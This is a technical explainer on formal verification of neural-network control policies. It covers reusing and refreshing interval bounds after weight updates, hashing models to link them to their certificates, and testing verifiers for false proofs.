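How much time reuse saves depends on which layers take the most time. In a policy that reads camera images, the early convolutional layers usually do most of the computation, so freezing them could avoid most of the work of computing new bounds. According to Ugare and colleagues, Cheng and Yan reused results in this kind of setting, after fine-tuning fully connected layers at the end of a self-driving car's vision system. Das and colleagues say Wei and Liu's work on online verification covers changes to the last layer of relatively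 small networks.

### Bounds for a range of weights

A verifier can prepare for future updates by computing bounds that hold for a range of weights. Wei and Liu use interval networks, whose weights are intervals, for online verification.

The rule for an affine layer follows from ordinary IBP. Let the layer have weights W and biases b, and let its input box have centre μ and radius r. Each weight may move by at most the corresponding entry of a matrix Δ, and each bias by at most the corresponding entry of a list β. Write the new weights as W + E, the new biases as b + e, and any input in the box as μ + d. The output is then

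> (W + E)(μ + d) + b + e = (Wμ + b) + Wd + E(μ + d) + e

The first bracket on the right is the old centre. As in ordinary IBP, the size of Wd is at most |W|r. No input in the box has a larger absolute value than |μ| + r, so E(μ + d) is at most Δ(|μ| + r), and e is at most β. The output therefore always lies within this distance of the old centre:

> new radius = |W|r + Δ(|μ| + r) + β

If each of the 12 parameters of the two-action policy can move by at most δ, the radius of each hidden pre-activation grows from 0.2 to 0.2 + 2.7δ. The two inputs are at most 1.1 and 0.6, so the weight changes contribute 1.7δ and the bias change contributes δ. After the ReLUs, h₁ is at least 0.3 − 2.7δ and h₂ is at most 0.3 + 2.7δ.

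In the merged last layer, every coefficient is the difference of two parameters, so it can move by 2δ. The coefficient of h₁ is at least 1 − 2δ, the coefficient of h₂ is at least −2δ, and the constant is at least −0.2 − 2δ. The margin is therefore at least

> (1 − 2δ)(0.3 − 2.7δ) − 2δ(0.3 + 2.7δ) − 0.2 − 2δ = 0.1 − 5.9δ

The δ² terms cancel, and the result is positive as long as δ is below 0.1/5.9, or about 0.0169. The certificate therefore remains valid as long as every parameter has changed by less than that. After an update, the program only has to compare each parameter with its value at the time of verification. If Adam moved a parameter by the full learning rate of 0.0003 in the same direction every time, it would reach this limit after about 56 updates.

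This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Lowering B's bias from 0.20 to 0.10 far exceeds the limit but raises the lowest margin to 0.2. The limit is also slightly cautious when all the parameters move in the worst possible way. The exact lowest margin is then 0.1 − 5.3δ, which stays positive until δ reaches about 0.0189. The calculated bound is lower because it combines worst cases that can't occur at the same observation. An update that fails the check therefore needs a new proof, but the policy may still be safe.

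Weight ranges become much less useful in larger networks, because small changes to many weights can add up in a single neuron, and later layers can amplify the combined effect.

If the new weights are already known, running IBP on them gives tighter bounds for about the same amount of work. A weight range is more useful when the bounds have to cover versions that don't exist yet. It can also cover quantised weights. Rounding each parameter to the nearest 1/32 moves it by at most 1/64, or about 0.0156, so the certificate for the two-action policy still holds. The program may also round sensor readings and intermediate values, and those errors need a separate allowance.

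### FANC: checking old templates on a new network

FANC, the tool from the 2022 paper on proof transfer, reuses templates after changes that may affect every layer. It is designed for approximate versions of a network, such as quantised networks or pruned ones, in which a program has set some of the weights to zero. It works as follows:

1. On the original network, FANC divides an image into regions. For each region it finds a large ε that it can verify and stores the resulting hidden-layer box as a template.
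2. It runs the new network once on the unperturbed image and widens each template to include a small box around the new hidden values.
3. It propagates each widened template through the remaining layers of the new network, and discards the template if it can't prove the property.
4. It propagates each query through the early layers of the new network. If the result lies inside a surviving template, the proof is complete. Otherwise FANC continues to the last layer as usual.

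The widening in step 2 is a heuristic, but it can't cause a false proof. Step 3 uses the new later layers and step 4 uses the new early layers, so the final proof doesn't depend on the old weights.

In the two-action policy's template, h₁ lies between 0.25 and 2. If B's bias rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the lowest margin in the template is 0.03, so the template passes the check. If the bias rises to 0.35, the lowest margin is −0.10, and FANC would discard the template.

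On quantised networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as verification from scratch, with a median speed-up of 1.55. On pruned networks, the median was 1.48. These figures exclude the time needed to build the templates. With that time included, the speed-up for verifying an original network and one quantised version ranged from 0.99 to 2.35. For an original network and nine pruned versions, it ranged from 1.36 to 1.73.

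Between 28% and 85% of the templates passed the check on the quantised networks, depending on the network and the number format. If a program copied the templates without checking them, 15% to 72% of the claims it relied on would be ones the verifier could not prove.

Policies usually need certificates for an ordinary box, in which every input can change by up to ε, and Ugare and colleagues report no overall gain from FANC on these. Templates save work when one image has hundreds of related queries, as with patches. If each observation has only one box, building a template takes more computation than proving the property directly.

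### IVAN: checking an old search tree again

The incremental verifier IVAN (Ugare et al., 2023) reuses the search tree of a branch-and-bound verifier. The tree records which ReLUs the verifier split, and its leaves are the final cases, such as "neuron 1 active and neuron 4 inactive".

A pre-activation is either negative or not, whatever the weights are, so the cases at the leaves together cover every input in the box for any network with the same architecture. A weight update can make this set of cases inefficient and can invalidate the bounds for each case, so IVAN recomputes all the bounds on the new network. If it can't prove a case, it splits that case further or finds a counterexample.

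Starting from the old leaves saves the time otherwise spent on larger cases that are too difficult to prove at once. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the old bounds, and prioritises the more effective ones when it has to split again. In the paper's example with four ReLUs, verification from scratch requires bounds for nine cases. Starting from the old leaves reduces this to five, and also removing a poor split reduces it to three.

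The geometric mean speed-up was 2.4× for image classifiers and 3.8× for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the largest was 43×. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount. For larger changes, such as those from practical quantisation, they found the trees were still similar.

### Updates that preserve certificates

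Developers can also restrict training so that old certificates remain valid, which Pham and Sun call certified continual learning. Their tests showed that a network can lose many of its certificates when it is retrained without such a restriction.

A verifier can use stored bounds for each neuron to run a simple test on any proposed update. For each layer, it applies the new weights to the previous layer's stored bounds and checks that the result lies within the layer's own stored bounds. If every layer passes, all the stored bounds hold for the new network, by the same induction used to prove IBP sound.

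The stored boxes need to be slightly wider than the ones IBP computes. IBP's box for h₁ is 0.3 to 0.7, so any update that lowered the bottom end even slightly would fail the test. If the program stores 0.26 to 0.74 instead, the certified margin falls from 0.1 to 0.06, but the first layer can change a little. B's bias can also rise to any value below 0.26, as long as the other parameters of the last layer stay the same. Raising it to 0.35 would fail the test, and the training program could then reject the update or try a smaller step.

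Parameter ranges can serve the same purpose. If the program moves every parameter back to within 0.0169 of its verified value after each update, the two-action policy keeps its certificate however long training continues. The ranges in *Provably Safe Model Updates* make this possible in larger networks.

The disadvantage is that the policy has less freedom to learn. A policy with certificates at 1,000 observations has to stay within the limits of all 1,000 at once, so a single observation with a thin margin can block a useful update. An old certificate may also preserve behaviour that is no longer desirable, such as always turning left in some situation after the road on the left has closed.

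### Savings compared with plain IBP

Reuse saves the most time when verification is slow. Reusing learned conflicts saved an average of 82 seconds per image in the search for the largest radius. FastCert's best result with interval bounds was for a network whose 750,000 queries took 4,966 seconds without templates, or about 6.6 milliseconds each. Templates halved that time, saving about 3.3 milliseconds per query.

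IBP needs only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so reusing a stored bound saves little. For a controller with four sensors, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two actions, IBP needs about 9,000 multiplications to bound the outputs. Checking whether a new box lies inside a stored one takes up to eight comparisons, so searching 1,000 stored boxes can take 8,000. That is nearly as many operations as computing a new bound, and the search may not find a match.

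Recomputing also usually gives a tighter bound than reusing an old one, and it avoids having to show that an old proof still applies. Each kind of reuse adds a condition that the software has to check correctly, and a mistake in that check can produce a false certificate. For a small policy that IBP can certify, saving a few milliseconds rarely justifies this risk. Reuse may be justified with a branch-and-bound verifier that needs minutes per observation, or with a large image-based policy whose early layers are frozen.

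## How to recompute bounds and tie them to a model

A team that runs IBP for every decision will still want to keep some results, such as the certification rate of a released policy or a log of certified actions. Teams with slower verifiers have little choice but to store bounds. Every stored bound needs a link to the exact policy it describes, which a cryptographic hash can provide. SHA-256, for example, turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number, and for practical purposes different data always give different numbers.

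### The procedure

1. Stop every update to the policy, including updates to the observation normaliser and to the running averages of batch normalisation.
2. Export the whole function from raw observation to action. This includes any clipping, the normaliser, the network with its adapters, and the rule that picks the action.
3. Fix the layer modes and the normaliser's statistics in the export, so that dropout is off and no later setting can turn it on.
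4. Compute a hash of everything the exported function uses.
5. Compute the bounds from the exported files, not from the training program's copy of the policy.
6. Store the hash with the bounds, the input box, the property and the verifier's version.
7. Before using a stored bound, compare its hash with the hash of the policy in use. If they differ, treat the property as unproved until the verifier has recomputed the bound.

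Step 5 matters because exporting can introduce errors. If the export leaves out the normaliser, for example, the robot will behave badly, but its certificates will still be true because the verifier analysed the same files that the robot loads. Comparing the actions of the exported policy and the training copy on a few hundred observations should reveal most such errors.

In pseudocode, the two halves of the procedure are:

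```
certify(files, x, ε):
    data   ← read the files once
    policy ← build the policy from data
    box    ← [x − ε, x + ε]
    action ← policy's action at x
    margin ← lowest IBP bound on action's margins over box
    save record (SHA256(data), box, action, margin, verifier version)

look_up(record, policy_hash, box):
    if record.hash ≠ policy_hash:      return "unproved"
    if box is not inside record.box:   return "unproved"
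    if record.margin ≤ 0:              return "unproved"
    return record.action, record.margin
```

If the policy consists of several files, the hashed data should include each file's name and length. Otherwise, moving some bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next would leave the hash unchanged.

A record for the two-action policy might look like this:

```
policy hash   SHA-256, 9c41…e07b (shortened)
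files         policy.onnx, normaliser.json, action_rule.json
box           x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1, x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, raw sensor units
property      score A − score B > 0
result        proved, margin at least 0.0999
method        IBP, merged last layer, outward rounding
verifier      name, version, hash of its code
arithmetic    single precision, runtime version, processor
```

The margin is slightly below 0.1 because the program rounds lower limits down, including when it prints them.

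If training raises B's bias from 0.20 to 0.35, the hash changes and the lookup returns "unproved". The hash also changes if the bias falls to 0.10, although the old certificate still holds. Saving identical weights with a new timestamp can change it too. Each of these false alarms requires one recomputation. During recomputation, the robot can keep running the old policy, whose records still match.

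### What a matching hash establishes

If two SHA-256 hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, since nobody is known to have found two different inputs with the same hash. But a matching hash doesn't show that the bound is correct, because a buggy verifier can compute a false bound from the right files. The hash also doesn't cover the hardware or the order of operations unless the hashed files specify them, so the record lists the arithmetic separately.

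A hash doesn't show who created a record either. Someone who can replace both the policy and its records can compute a new hash. A digital signature on each record prevents this as long as the signing key stays secret.

### A policy that changes after the check

The check can fail if a program reads the files twice, once to hash them and again to load the policy. If a training job saves a new checkpoint under the same name between the two reads, the check passes, but the robot runs the new weights with the old certificates. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The program can prevent it by reading the files once and using the same bytes for the hash and the policy.

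The same error can happen in memory. One thread compares the hashes, another loads new weights into the same network, and the first then picks an action. A safer design never modifies a loaded policy, but puts each new version into a new object with its hash and records. The controller switches objects only between decisions. If a policy learns while it operates, the program should compute each bound and its action from the same copy of the weights.

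Some libraries also keep values derived from old weights. PyTorch's autocast mode, which runs parts of a network at lower precision, can store converted copies of the weights. A program that loads a new checkpoint without leaving this mode may run some layers with the old weights and others with the new ones. Lightrun's *[Bug] Reloading saved parameters into a variational model hurts performance* reproduces a similar report about GPyTorch, a library for Gaussian processes. Loading saved parameters into an existing model gave different test results from loading them into a new one. According to a reply, loading did not clear the model's cached calculations. Comparing file hashes would not detect either problem, because both can occur when the program loads the right file.

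Starting a new process for each version avoids these leftovers. Periodically hashing the weights in memory would detect updates and bit flips that happen after loading, but it would miss converted copies stored elsewhere.

### Refreshing stored bounds in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* shows the basic steps for computing bounds. The user wraps a PyTorch model in a `BoundedModule`, attaches ε to an input and calls `compute_bounds`. The library applies ε to whatever the wrapped model receives. If ε is in raw sensor units, the wrapped model therefore has to include the normaliser.

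The wrapper stores bounds on the nodes of the network's graph. An ordinary `forward` call clears them by default, but the option `clear_forward_only` keeps them. Calling `compute_bounds` with `reuse_ibp` and no method reuses the saved IBP bounds. auto_LiRPA's manual page doesn't cover what happens to stored results when the weights change, so users need their own rule. The simplest is to build a new `BoundedModule` from the exported policy after every change, pass the input explicitly and leave the reuse options off.

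Some stored items can survive a weight change:

| Stored item | After a weight change |
|---|---|
| Intermediate bounds, including files from `save_intermediate` | Delete |
| Saved IBP bounds | Recompute |
| Slopes of the lower lines for ReLUs | Can stay, but may give loose bounds |
| Coefficients that turn scores into margins | Can stay if the actions and the property are the same |

The option `reuse_alpha` reuses saved slopes, which remain sound because any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, whatever the weights are. The upper lines still need new intermediate bounds.

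The bounds that `save_intermediate` returns also depend on when the user calls it. If the user calls it before `compute_bounds`, it returns IBP bounds by default, so a file thought to contain CROWN bounds may contain looser ones. The looser bounds are sound if the weights match the model, but they could make a later proof fail for no apparent reason.

The two-action policy is a good test for any IBP program. The lowest margin for action A should be 0.1 if the program merges the last layer with the property and −0.6 if it bounds the scores separately. The cache also needs testing, which a developer can do by changing one bias and confirming that the program rejects the old record.

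### TorchLean's parameter store

TorchLean keeps the weights and the input box in a parameter store, separate from the network's graph. The IBP function takes the graph and the store as arguments, so the weights it uses are visible in the call. The hash comparison is still necessary because a caller can pass an old store by mistake.

LeanDojo's manual calls a claim "proved" if Lean has a theorem for it, "checked" if Lean has recomputed or validated an imported result, and "assumed" if it depends on something outside Lean. For the two-action policy, the claim that IBP's box contains every output is proved, because the policy uses only linear layers and ReLUs. If the policy runs on a graphics processor, the claim that the processor's code performs those operations correctly is assumed. Tests can support that assumption but don't prove it.

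The manual also ranks results by strength. The weakest is that the program runs without an error, which is all a team shows if it reports only that "the verifier ran successfully." The second is that the graph is well formed, and the third is that a checker accepts a particular certificate. The fourth adds a theorem that covers every operation in the graph. The fifth also links the theorem's arithmetic to the running program's arithmetic.

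TorchLean also addresses errors in the export. For a limited set of operations, it includes a proof that the compiled graph computes the same function as the original program. Other exporters usually rely on tests for this.

### Recomputing a certificate or checking its format

A format check, which the manual calls a structural check, confirms that a certificate has the right layer names, sizes and type of property. It can't detect a stale certificate, because training changes none of these. In the example with B's bias at 0.35, the old certificate with its margin of 0.1 would still pass this check.

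TorchLean's checker recomputes the bounds for each node. It reads the bounds it has already checked for earlier nodes, takes the weights from the parameter store, applies the bounding rule and compares the result with the certificate. With the new bias, it would compute a lowest margin of −0.05 and reject the certificate, which lists 0.1.

The comparison allows a small tolerance because writing numbers as decimals can change them slightly. With a tolerance of 0.001, a certificate that lists a lowest margin of 0.0001 could pass even when the recomputed value is −0.0001. A program should therefore use the recomputed value to decide whether a property holds.

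Certificates from α,β-CROWN can also mark a ReLU as always active or always inactive in a given case. TorchLean compares this with the interval for the neuron's pre-activation and rejects "inactive" if the interval extends above zero. LeanDojo lists these intervals among the contents of the certificate, so they need checking too. Otherwise, the stale neuron from the earlier example would pass, because its old interval of −0.5 to −0.1 agrees with "inactive".

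Recomputing an IBP certificate takes as long as computing the original bound, so storing the certificate saves no time. A stored certificate can save a lot of time for slower methods, because an optimiser may need many passes to find good slopes and a search may try many splits, while a checker only has to evaluate the final choices. Some verifiers export only the final cases of a search with their claimed bounds. Without the calculation behind those bounds, Lean can only check their format, and the user has to trust the verifier.

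### How developers test verifiers

Recomputing a bound with a faulty verifier produces another faulty bound. Verification contests detect errors mainly by comparing tools' results, but this fails when one tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformer problems, and no competing tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

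*SoundnessBench* avoids this problem because its counterexamples are known. Its 206 false properties are spread over 26 small networks and mixed with ordinary properties, so developers can't assume that every property is false. The table shows how many false properties each verifier wrongly reported as proven for three types of network.

| Verifier | Average pooling | Tanh | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
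| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | 7 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | 4 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 18 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 of 20 | 0 of 18 | Not supported |

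None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the other 148 properties, which included every property of the fully connected and plain convolutional ReLU networks. This is reassuring for typical policies, although a verifier that proves few properties also has few chances to give a false proof. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary properties, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when splitting activations.

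The average-pooling errors arose because auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if a pooling window always moved by its own width. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share this library, so they gave the same false results. A useful cross-check has to come from a verifier with separate code for computing bounds. A record also needs the verifier's version, because after the fix a team would have to recompute old certificates for networks with average-pooling layers, even if the networks had not changed.

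When two verifiers disagree, running the network on the reported counterexample shows which one is wrong. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes a tool that then shrinks the network to make the verifier's bug easier to find. It replaces the ReLUs in a layer with fixed linear functions or merges pairs of neurons, then runs both verifiers again. If they still disagree, or the faulty one still returns a false counterexample, the tool keeps the smaller network.

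DelBugV removed 96.8% of the neurons on average when applied to 13 disagreements from the 2021 verification contest, involving four verifiers. In the largest case, 12 of 9,326 neurons remained. Six of the final networks had no hidden layers, so a developer could work out the correct answer by hand. The method needs a known error, so it complements *SoundnessBench* instead of replacing it.

### The cost of recomputing

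The table estimates how long recomputing bounds for 10,000 test observations would take, one at a time. The times per observation are measurements, except for branch and bound, where we again assume one minute. The measurements come from different machines and networks, so the estimates only show rough orders of magnitude.

| Method and network | Time per observation | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
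| Fast-Lin, tiny cart-pole policy | 0.44 milliseconds | 4.4 seconds |
| IBP, digit classifier | 6.6 milliseconds | 66 seconds |
| α-CROWN in Luna, aircraft collision avoidance | 1.41 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| α-CROWN in auto_LiRPA, aircraft collision avoidance | 6.19 seconds | 17 hours |
| Branch and bound | 1 minute | 7 days |

The α-CROWN times come from *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026). α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that searches for the best slopes, and Luna is the paper's C++ implementation of it. auto_LiRPA probably spends much of its time starting up, since it took about 4.8 seconds even on networks with almost nothing to compute, compared with 0.53 seconds for Luna. A program that starts once and then processes all 10,000 observations might need about four hours with auto_LiRPA and two and a half with Luna.

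A graphics processor doesn't always make auto_LiRPA faster. On the aircraft networks, which have about 13,000 parameters, it raised the average time from 6.19 to 13.06 seconds. On much larger image classifiers, it reduced the average from 137 to 25 seconds, even though the 25-second figure includes networks that had timed out without it.

Recomputing all 10,000 bounds after every training update is impractical even with IBP. Each recomputation takes 66 seconds, so 100,000 of them would take 76 days. Certifying only 20 saved checkpoints would take 22 minutes. Small controllers need far less time. For the one described earlier, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, bounding all 10,000 observations takes about 90 million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do this in under a second if the program processes the observations in batches.

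A controller that makes 20 decisions per second has 50 milliseconds for each. The measured IBP and Fast-Lin times fit easily, but the α-CROWN times don't. With IBP, the controller can compute a new bound for every decision. Hashing the weights every time would be wasteful, because hashing the small controller's 18 kilobytes of parameters would probably take longer than running IBP. Hashing them once, when the policy loads, and logging that hash with each bound is enough.

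For test sets that need branch and bound, a team can run IBP first and use the slower verifier only on the observations IBP fails to certify. If IBP certifies 95% of the 10,000 observations, the remaining 500 take a little over eight hours at one minute each, so the whole test can run overnight.
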